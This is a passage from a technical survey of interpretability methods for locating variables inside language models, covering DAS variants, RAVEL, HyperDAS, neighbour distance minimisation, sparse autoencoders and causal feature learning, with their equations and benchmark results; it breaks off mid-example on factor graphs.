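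The location of the high scores is further evidence. For the two successful models, the IIA was high in layer 10 at a token just after the price, dropped over the next few tokens, and rose again at the last token before the answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes comparing the price with the bounds soon after reading it, and later copies the results to the position where it produces the answer. For the two rejected models, the IIA was above the baseline almost everywhere, with no clear pattern.

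Among 100 sampled training runs, the boundary shrank to zero in the unsuccessful ones, leaving no coordinates to swap. In the successful ones, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 coordinates, and IIA stayed stable as the subspace shrank. A variable therefore does not need the whole space, but these are probably not minimum sizes, given the much smaller subspaces in the 2026 studies.

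### Whether the result transfers, and what chance can produce

A rotation with millions of adjustable numbers might fit only the prompts used in training. To check this, Wu and colleagues froze the learned rotations and tested them on changed prompts.

They first trained a rotation for A on one price range, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on another, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. A true-or-false variable should not depend on which amounts the network compared, so the same subspace should work for both. The best IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the new one, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy.

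For the model with A and B, adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap," lowered the best IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83, although this shifted every later token to a new position. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave a best IIA of 0.83, but IIA dropped in the top few layers at the last token. This suggests that by those layers Alpaca has begun to combine the result of the comparison with the particular word it will output.

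A further control tested how much of the score could come from the search itself. At a layer and token with one of the highest scores, Wu and colleagues kept the learned boundaries but replaced the learned rotation with a random one, and the IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Swapping the right number of coordinates is therefore not enough if they point in the wrong directions.

Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA network with random weights, which got almost none of the price problems right. The IIA still reached as much as 69% at some tokens. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%, and the swaps seemed to do something similar, making the network output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. The researchers could also find a subspace that made it output "dog" or "give". The IIA dropped to 0% on all the changed prompts, and also when they moved the rotation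 to another random network.

This control is a reason to distrust middling scores. The two rejected models of Alpaca scored 0.70 and 0.72, barely above the score the search found in a network that had learned nothing. The transfer tests are more convincing, because the accidental subspace failed all of them and Alpaca's did not. Wu and colleagues expect very large networks to contain more accidental structure of this kind, so the tests may matter more for later models. However, all of their tests used the price task, so they do not show that Alpaca uses the same variables for other comparisons.

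### Several explanations for one behaviour

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applied Boundless DAS to a question with no single right high-level model. A text introduces a technician as "they", then mentions a customer as "she", and the language model must choose a pronoun for the technician. It might retrieve the technician's pronoun from the text ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he").

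Trinley and colleagues trained Boundless DAS at every second layer of six models and found a subspace for each of these mechanisms in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, the best IIA was 1.00 for retrieval and for recency, and 0.90 for the stereotype. These scores couldn't show whether the subspaces differed, because the mechanisms often predict the same pronoun.

Trinley and colleagues built three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism, and tested every frozen rotation on all of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rotations for retrieval and for the stereotype scored 0.94 and 0.81 on the same dataset, and both scored below 0.40 on the other two. The recency rotation showed the opposite pattern. They conclude that retrieval and the stereotype have overlapping subspaces, while recency has its own. Boundless DAS had learned a size for each of the three subspaces, but the researchers needed this separate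 test to find that probably only two were distinct.

### RAVEL and the test for side effects

The same problem arises with facts. A language model's activations for "Paris" encode its country, continent, language and more, and editing a subspace to change the continent may change the others as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 563 to 3,552 examples and at least four attributes for each type.

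Suppose the target attribute is the continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". The same swap should have no effect on the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the percentage that leave other attributes unchanged. The overall score averages them:

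Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A swap that did nothing would score about 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, which makes 50 the baseline for the overall score. Copying the whole activation vector scored only 40.5 on cities and other entities that were not in the training data, while ordinary DAS scored 56.5.

DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, so nothing in its training penalizes changing other attributes too. Huang and colleagues added a second loss for swaps that should not change the answer. Their version, multi-task DAS, scored 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts about familiar entities.

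Huang and colleagues varied the size of the subspace from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions and found that larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions. Learning the size only from swaps that should change the answer would do little to keep the subspace small.

Some attributes were hard to separate at any size. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, and all five methods that trained on labels had difficulty separating these pairs. This may reflect how Llama 2, the model in these experiments, stores knowledge, rather than a weakness of any one method. But Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of each entity's name, and they noted that attributes might be spread over several tokens or layers.

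### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and directions

HyperDAS automates the choice of tokens. Its second network, which Sun and colleagues call a hypernetwork, reads the description of the concept. It can also attend to the language model's activations on the base and source prompts, and it combines all this information into a single vector that represents the concept.

The hypernetwork uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving each base token unchanged. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it should pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris". During training the choice is soft. If "nna" gets a weight of 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for staying unchanged, the replacement is a mixture of both activations in those proportions. At evaluation, HyperDAS keeps only the pairs in which each token is the other's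 highest-scoring partner, and it swaps those pairs completely.

To choose the directions, HyperDAS starts with one set of 128 orthogonal directions that all concepts share, and reflects it differently for each concept. The hypernetwork outputs a vector v, and the reflection, known as a Householder transformation, is

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

In two dimensions, v = (1, −1) gives the reflection that swaps the two coordinates, so the direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so orthogonal directions stay orthogonal. The hypernetwork can therefore change the orientation of a whole subspace by outputting a single vector, without learning a new matrix for each attribute. When Sun and colleagues compared these vectors, those for the same attribute clustered together, and those for latitude and longitude were very similar.

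HyperDAS was tested on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B, with one hypernetwork trained for each type of entity. Multi-task DAS used the last token of the entity's name. The table gives the Cause score followed by the Iso score. The last column shows results for a variant of HyperDAS that must treat base and source prompts alike when it chooses tokens.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
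|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from cities and verbs. The two methods are nearly tied for Nobel laureates. A single HyperDAS trained on all five types averaged 80.7, still better than multi-task DAS. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one attribute, but its memory use doesn't grow with the number of attributes. For all 23 attributes, it needed 68 gigabytes, compared with about 110 for multi-task DAS.

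### Whether HyperDAS finds information or inserts it

Sun and colleagues worry that a search this powerful could produce the right answers without finding where the language model encodes anything. A flexible enough intervention could steer the model towards the counterfactual label by adding information that was not already there.

Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS was taking a shortcut. Suppose the target is a city's latitude and the base prompt is about the city's country. The swap should leave the answer unchanged. The hypernetwork could detect from the prompt that the attributes differed, and it learned to make no swap in these cases. This gives a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from country. They fixed this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute.

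HyperDAS could also exploit the soft pairing of tokens. With no penalty on pairing one source token with many base tokens, it copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, it blended all the activations together. With the soft swaps used in training, both versions scored about 94, the same as a version with a sensible penalty. The problem appeared only when evaluation required one-to-one pairing, and the blending version then failed completely.

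HyperDAS's choice of tokens gives more reason for doubt. If a variable has a definite location, HyperDAS should read and write it in the same place. But for cities with three-token names, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95% of source prompts and mostly wrote to the second-last token in base prompts. The symmetric variant, which has to read and write in the same place, averaged 76.9, barely ahead of multi-task DAS. It did as well as the original on cities, so the gain there does not depend on reading and writing in different places. On verbs, its Cause score fell from 93.0 to 42.3, which makes the original verb result weaker evidence of where the model encodes tense.

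In layer 29, HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. Punctuation was not previously known to store facts about cities. It may store them, or it may only be a convenient place from which to steer the answer. RAVEL scores cannot distinguish these possibilities because they measure only what the language model outputs after the swap.

### Doing without a high-level model

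Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that Boundless DAS, multi-task DAS and HyperDAS each removed some choices that DAS left to the researcher, but all still took their labels from a high-level model that someone had written in advance. IIA depends on that model's answers but not its inner workings, so Muratore and Mathis require only a list of the answers a variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change them.

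One example is a question about the colour of coconuts, with four choices labelled X, C, P and A. The right answer, brown, is the second choice. The list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that a swap should carry over the position of the source's answer. If the source's right answer is its fourth choice, the model should answer A after the swap. The training target is the set of probabilities that the frozen language model gave to the source's four choices, so nobody has to supply the right answer to either question.

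Training on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones helps on questions the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested this on science questions, which no short algorithm can solve and of which Gemma 2 got about 80% right. A swap should transfer the model's answer to the source question, even if that answer is wrong. On 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, training on the model's answers transferred its answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for training on the correct answers. Most earlier evaluations could not have revealed this difference because they discarded questions that the model got wrong.

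On the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, the method performed about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. It did worse on RAVEL, which Muratore and Mathis attribute to the model spreading its probability over many possible answers. They took the size of each subspace from the DAS baseline and searched the benchmark's fixed token positions at every layer, so their method does not learn the settings that Boundless DAS and HyperDAS learn. The list of answers can also be hard to write. For the carry in two-digit addition, the list must contain the sums with and without the carry, so someone still has to solve the problem first.

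## Finding candidate variables without labels

Every method so far requires a person to specify what to look for, through either a high-level model or a list of answers. Researchers therefore can't use them to find variables they haven't thought of. Unlabelled methods use only the patterns in a large sample of activations to propose directions or subspaces that might correspond to variables.

### Why exclusive features can share a subspace

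*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduced neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which divides a layer's whole activation space into subspaces. The method builds on the idea of superposition, which is that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. A feature here is one specific property of the input, such as "the previous token is 'the'".

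Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, a simple network takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero. If only a is present, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network recovers 1, 0 and 0. If a and b are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers only half of each. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

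The plane can therefore hold three features as long as no two occur together. Earlier work on superposition had stressed sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusiveness may matter more, and the values of a single variable are always mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. Values of different variables do occur together and would interfere if they shared a subspace. The network can avoid this by keeping them at right angles, which would give each variable its own subspace.

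Huang and Hahn tested this on a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. They split the features into two groups of 20. In each example, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, every direction in one group was orthogonal to every direction in the other, each group took up five dimensions, and the reconstruction missed only about 6% of the variance.

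The separation was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together. When four groups had to fit into 10 dimensions, the two largest groups overlapped. A real network might also represent two variables in the same subspace if it has too few dimensions or if the variables are seldom relevant at the same time.

### Finding the subspaces from distances

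The researchers knew the features in the toy network, but in a language model they have only the activations, and NDM relies on the distances between these. Huang and Hahn explain why with a three-dimensional example. One group of three features lies in the xy plane, like those above, and a second group of two lies on the z axis, one pointing up and the other down. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group.

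If we project the activations onto the xy plane, they all fall on three lines, one for each feature. If we instead divide the space into the xz plane and the y axis, the xz plane mixes the two groups. Points there can combine any strength of a feature from one group with any strength of a feature from the other, so they spread over the whole plane. Points on a few lines are much closer to their nearest neighbours than points spread over a plane. For 100 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.005 on a line of length 1 and about 0.05 on a unit square.

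NDM therefore looks for the division that makes these distances small. Like DAS, it learns an orthogonal matrix R, and it then cuts the rotated coordinates into S blocks. For N activations, let ĥₙ(s) be block s of activation n after the rotation, and let n* be the activation whose block s is closest to it. The loss is

Loss(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance( ĥₙ(s), ĥₙ*(s) ), subject to RᵀR = I

An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each block. In one block, the neighbour might come from a text with the same current token, and in another from a text on the same topic. NDM searches a large sample for these neighbours, adjusts R to bring each pair closer, and repeats the search with new activations.

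The constraint RᵀR = I rules out a trivial solution in which R shrinks every activation, and therefore every distance, to zero. An orthogonal matrix preserves the distance between any two activations, so it can change only how that distance is divided among the blocks. The loss does not use the network's output or any information about what the inputs mean.

Huang and Hahn also connect the loss to total correlation, which measures how strongly several variables depend on one another:

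C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, and the last term is the entropy of all the blocks together. Two fair coins have an entropy of one bit each. If they land independently, their joint entropy is two bits and C is 0. If they always match, their joint entropy is one bit and C is 1.

Rotating the activations doesn't change their joint entropy, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the separate entropies also lowers C. A standard entropy estimator uses the logarithm of nearest-neighbour distances, so shorter distances give a lower estimate. NDM should therefore make the blocks more independent, even in a network whose features do not form neat exclusive groups. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. NDM minimises the distances rather than their logarithms, because taking the logarithm did not help in early experiments.

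### Merging blocks that depend on each other

Gradient descent can't choose the number or sizes of the blocks, for the same reason it can't choose the size of a subspace in DAS. NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size and trains R for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other, and divides it by the number of dimensions in the pair. If the result is above a threshold, NDM merges the pair and looks for nearest neighbours in the combined block from then on. Training stops when no pair is above the threshold.

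For the toy network with 40 features, NDM began with six blocks of two dimensions. Each block came to depend on only one group of features, and merging produced two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group. In a version with four groups, the two pairs of blocks that belonged together scored 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair scored below 0.03. In toy networks with 160 and 400 features, NDM came close to the correct division but did not fully match it because R sometimes converged to a poor solution.

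The merging rule is a problem for variables that are correlated in the data. Huang and Hahn expect that NDM might merge a city's country and continent because the two have high mutual information. A high-level model could still treat them as two variables, and a researcher might be able to change one inside the network without changing the other. NDM looks for variables that vary independently across a sample of text, which are not always the ones a researcher can change independently inside the network.

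### Tests on GPT-2

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, a language model with known circuits for a few tasks. A circuit is the set of parts that a network uses for a task, together with the information they pass on. In one task, the network completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32.

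From these circuits, they chose five combinations of a piece of information and a layer: the previous token, the position of the repeated name (tested at two layers), the repeated name itself, and the last two digits of the starting year. They swapped one subspace at a time, using a source input where that piece of information differed, and measured how much the output changed. If one subspace corresponds to the variable, swapping it should produce nearly all of the effect.

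They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If Δᵢ is the effect of swapping subspace i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

A Gini score of 0 means that all subspaces have the same effect. The score is highest when only one subspace has an effect. With S subspaces, this maximum is 1 − 1/S, so it is 0.75 for four subspaces and approaches 1 as the number grows. In the test about years, swapping one of the 13 subspaces lowered the total probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, and the Gini score was 0.72. After looking at examples like this one, Huang and Hahn decided that a good division should score above 0.6.

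A division could score well by putting everything in one huge subspace. Huang and Hahn therefore calculated two more scores for each test, one with each effect divided by the subspace's number of dimensions and one with it divided by the subspace's variance. The table shows the averages over the five tests.

| Division of the space | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall average |
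|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Original neurons | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM's lead over the strongest baseline comes almost entirely from the two adjusted scores. Clusters of SAE features concentrated the raw effect about as well, and did better than NDM for the repeated name and for its position at the later layer. But they tended to put the information in large subspaces, which leaves more room for unrelated information.

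The score of 0.71 is also the best of 24 combinations of settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. Still, 22 of the 24 combinations beat 0.56, the best result from a search over settings for the SAE clusters, and the lowest score was 0.52. The two best combinations dropped from 0.71 to about 0.6 when the activations came from OpenWebText, a text collection similar to GPT-2's training data, instead of MiniPile, which Huang and Hahn normally used. They suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more diverse.

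### Larger models and the limits of NDM

Researchers know much less about the circuits of larger models, so Huang and Hahn wrote prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B that should trigger two separate mechanisms. One prompt contains the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and, later, a question about the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Qwen gave the answer in the prompt about 60% of the time.

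They made two kinds of source input. One replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model has nothing to recall but can still copy. The other replaces only the first mention, which should prevent copying because the false statement is now about someone else. They then swapped each subspace at every token position.

In Qwen, one subspace with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions affected only recall. Swapping in its value from the first kind of source made the model choose the answer in the prompt every time, while using the second kind did not change how often the model gave the recalled answer. Another, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces that affected mainly one mechanism. With the baseline divisions, subspaces that affected one mechanism usually affected the other too.

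These results show that NDM can separate the two mechanisms in models of this size, but not how reliably it does so, because Huang and Hahn chose the layers based on preliminary experiments and reported the settings that worked best. The swaps alone also don't show what the subspaces encode. The subspace that affected recall might have carried only Planck's identity, which the model needs to look up the facts. But Huang and Hahn also read texts that produced similar activations in that subspace, and concluded that it encodes recalled facts about the person just named, such as being an economist.

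NDM has several other limits:

- The blocks started at 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and at least 64 in the larger models, and merging can only make them bigger. A variable with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, may need only a tiny subspace and would end up in a block with other information.
- NDM assumes that different variables have orthogonal subspaces, which may not hold in a real network.
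- It takes about two hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, to divide a single layer of GPT-2 Small, and about eight hours for a layer of either larger model.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of variables

Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative. An SAE calculates a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of features, usually far more than the activation has dimensions. It then tries to rebuild the activation h by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

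fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

In a common version, training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and the directions d, which all have length 1, to minimise

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

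One feature can represent whether something is present and how strongly, such as how much a text is about medicine, but it can't represent a variable with many values. A feature's strength is never negative, so even two opposite values along a single line need two features.

The penalty also encourages an SAE to split up variables that occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Suppose a network encodes the day of the week as seven points on a circle of radius 1. Two features at right angles could represent a day halfway between them, but each would need a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A feature pointing at that day would need a strength of only 1. If the dictionary has room, the SAE can lower its loss by learning a separate feature for each day, but the dictionary doesn't record that the seven features belong together.

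Splitting a variable this way makes it hard to intervene on. In Huang and Hahn's example, one feature represents "the previous token is John" and another represents "the previous token is Mary". If the base input has John and the source has Mary, copying only the Mary feature produces an activation that encodes both names as the previous token. Copying only the John feature removes John without adding Mary. A proper swap has to copy both features, so the researcher must already know that they represent values of the same variable. Huang and Hahn therefore grouped SAE features into clusters before using them as a baseline.

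Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, raise the same objection to SAEs. They also found that, on average, 75% of the SAE features active on an input were not directly interpretable from its context. Their alternative is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides activation space into thousands of regions and learns a small subspace for each one. It describes an activation x in region k as

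x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are 10 directions along which activations in that region vary, and z gives the position along them. One region of Llama 3.1 8B covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another covers the word "National" and separates the contexts in which it appears.

An MFA can therefore keep related values together in one region without assuming that the same directions matter everywhere. But it sometimes spreads a single concept, such as emotions, over several neighbouring regions, and someone still has to recognise that these belong together.

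### How unlabelled methods compare with DAS

The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues directly compares labelled and unlabelled methods. It uses SAEs that other researchers had already trained and published. The unlabelled methods supplied the directions (SAE features, principal components and ordinary neurons), but Mueller and colleagues used labels from the high-level model to learn which ones to swap.

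The table gives the average IIA across layers for Gemma 2, in percent. The last column is for copying the whole activation vector.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position of the right choice | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Science questions: letter of the right choice | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Colour questions: position of the right choice | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
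| Colour questions: letter of the right choice | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| A city's language | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Average of the seven | 76 | 66 | 59 | 59 | 50 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns new directions for each variable, and Mueller and colleagues treat its scores as a target for unlabelled methods. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative because both used the same labelled selection. SAE features scored lower than neurons for all seven variables in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma. If SAEs had isolated these variables, choosing among their features should have worked better than choosing among neurons.

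Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as the worst option apart from copying the whole vector. The table doesn't fully support this for Gemma, where principal components scored lower on four of the seven variables. The colour task may put principal components at a disadvantage, because it has only about 100 training examples from which to calculate them. Differences of about a point may also be noise. Muratore and Mathis note that benchmark scores come from a single training run. When they repeated one of their own experiments three times, the results varied by 0.9 points either way.

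The next round of entries did not narrow the gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists two new methods for locating variables, both from the same team, and both extend DAS and train on labels. For cities in Llama, the simpler method raised the average from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country, and from 63% to 72% for language.

Shafran and colleagues report that MFAs did better than SAEs on the benchmark, beat neurons selected using labels on five of eight tasks, and were often competitive with DAS. The weak scores for SAE features may therefore be due more to using single directions as the unit than to the lack of labels.

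All of these scores measure how well a method recovers variables that people had already thought of. A method that doesn't use labels could propose a useful variable that nobody had considered and still score badly, because the benchmark would have no label for that variable.

### Naming a subspace and testing the name

Someone still has to work out what each subspace encodes. Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million activations from GPT-2. Half of the source texts were ordinary writing, and the other half were sentences from the two tasks. To interpret a subspace, they took one activation, kept only the part in that subspace, and searched for other activations whose parts in the subspace pointed in nearly the same direction. They then read the matching texts to see what they had in common.

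For the word "a" in "under a different licence", at layer 4, the matching texts in one subspace all had "a" as the current token. In another, the previous token was "under". In a third, the token was at about position 118 in its text, and in a fourth, the text was about licences or permission. Each subspace mostly kept the same role for other inputs, so reading a few examples was often enough to suggest a name for it. With an SAE, a researcher would have to inspect the features one by one.

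The researcher's choices still affect the variable's values. Huang and Hahn usually counted two activations as matching if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.85. In the position subspace, this threshold matched texts in which the token had roughly the same position. Raising it to 0.99 made the positions much closer. The activations don't determine whether the variable's values should be exact positions or broad stretches of text.

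People can also find a pattern too easily. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to label the directions within their regions from the 12 texts at each extreme, and checked its labels against those of graduate students. Both could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. Most of the directions may have a clear meaning, but almost any small set of texts has something in common, so a plausible label alone is weak evidence that a direction has one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends observational methods that take little compute mainly for generating and screening hypotheses, and causal methods for firmer claims about mechanisms.

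A researcher can test an interpretation of a subspace by using it to predict the effect of a swap. In the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 works out which name is repeated by using a record, stored just after each name, of what the previous token was. If the second subspace in the example encodes the previous token, swapping it should exchange these records and make the network treat the wrong name as the repeated one. Swapping this subspace lowered the network's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured in raw output scores, by an average of 3.60 across 1,000 such sentences. Swapping the next most effective subspace lowered it by only 0.03.

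The swap and the matching texts therefore support the same interpretation of the subspace. But the swap involved only people's names, so a subspace that recorded the previous token only when it was a name would have passed this test too. The swap also doesn't show that the subspace encodes nothing else. Showing that would require swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, like those used for RAVEL's Iso score.

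Some subspaces are hard to describe simply. One at layer 4 seemed to record whether the current token had appeared before if the token was fairly uncommon, and the token itself otherwise. This could be a single variable that the network uses, or NDM may have failed to separate two variables. Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for two of the 11 subspaces at layer 4 or for four of the 13 at layer 9.

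A subspace can also have a large effect even if it is hard to interpret. In one subspace at layer 8, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so searching for similar directions revealed little. Yet in the test for the position of the repeated name, that subspace had the largest effect, 2.31 compared with 0.78 for the next. Huang and Hahn suggest it may be part of a more general signal that marks which parts of the text later layers should ignore.

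Even naming the variables correctly does not show how they affect one another. Huang and Hahn propose examining the network's weights to see which subspaces each component reads from and writes to. This would link the subspaces of different layers into a circuit that holds for every input. They leave building such a circuit to future work.

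## Learning the variables together with their causal graph

Sparse autoencoders and neighbour distance minimisation propose variables for one layer. It is harder to learn the whole high-level model, including the variables, their values and the arrows between them. Most methods for this come from general research on causality, and researchers have tested them more often on simulated images, neurons and springs than on trained networks.

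### Grouping inputs by their effects

Causal feature learning treats two low-level states as the same value of a high-level variable if they have the same effect. For a bird that pecks at anything red, crimson and scarlet targets would count as the same value because both make it peck.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A behaviour T, such as a neuron firing, either happens or doesn't. When a hidden coin toss comes up heads, a vertical bar is added to the image and T becomes more likely, but the bar doesn't cause that increase. A second coin toss determines whether the image has a horizontal bar, which itself makes T more likely.

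For example, suppose the probability of T is 0.1 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and that a horizontal bar adds 0.3 in both cases.

| Image | Probability of T when someone only observes the image | Probability of T when an experimenter supplies the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An experimenter who supplies an image doesn't change the coin, which still comes up heads half the time. Without a horizontal bar, the probability of T is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, whether or not there is a vertical bar. Grouping images by the last column gives two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one, and these are the two values of the learned variable. Although drawing a vertical bar has no effect on T, the vertical bar predicts T better than the horizontal bar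 does. T occurs with 65% of images that have a vertical bar and 25% of those that don't, compared with 60% and 30% for the horizontal bar.

Running an experiment on every possible image would be impractical. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in almost all cases, images with the same observed probability of T also have the same effect on T. Testing one image from each observed class is then enough, which means four experiments in this example. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, if heads without a horizontal bar gave a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would have the same observed probability of T despite having different effects on it.

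They then trained a small neural network on data from this kind of model and used it to find the smallest edit to an image that would change the behaviour. Almost 40% of the edits failed at first. After 20 rounds of testing edits and retraining, about 6% failed, and the network had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one.

This version needs someone to name the behaviour T in advance. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, learn the effect as well. They put two inputs in the same class if every output is as likely after one as after the other, and two outputs in the same class if they are equally likely after every input.

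They tested this on 10,000 images and 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons produce a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in their own rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split every class in two because of this irrelevant rhythm. Clustering them by their probability given each image recovered the four correct classes: pulse, 30 Hz rhythm, both and neither.

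In both versions, a person decides which measurements are inputs and which are outputs, so the only arrow in the high-level model is fixed from the start. This seriously limits their use for explaining a neural network, whose inputs and outputs are already known. If a network solved the price task perfectly, grouping the problems by their effect on its answer would give one class for yes and one for no. The variables A and B would not appear, because they are intermediate steps.

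### Replacing many arrows with a few factors

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn intermediate variables and the causal arrows between them. Their method, UCAD, assumes that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects, so that a few unobserved variables, called factors, can carry all the influence between the low-level variables. In a factor graph, every arrow runs from a low-level variable to a factor or from a factor to a low-level variable. Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced these graphs in 2022 to learn the arrows between low-level variables. Saulus and colleagues show that the factors can also serve as a high-level model.

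Suppose there are four low-level variables, and X₁ and X₂ each affect both X₃ and X₄. We can record these arrows in a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if Xᵢ affects Xⱼ. A single factor Z can replace all four arrows by reading X₁ and X₂ and writing to X₃ and X₄. The matrix Q records which variables each factor reads, and R records which variables it writes to:

```
    | 1 |                              | 0 0 1 1 |
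Q = | 1 |     Rᵀ = | 0 0 1 1 |     A = | 0 0 1 1 |
    | 0 |                              | 0 0 0 0 |
    | 0 |                              | 0 0 0 0 |
```

A is the Boolean product of Q and Rᵀ. For factors numbered k = 1, 2, …, its entries are

Aᵢⱼ = OR over k of ( Qᵢₖ AND Rⱼₖ )

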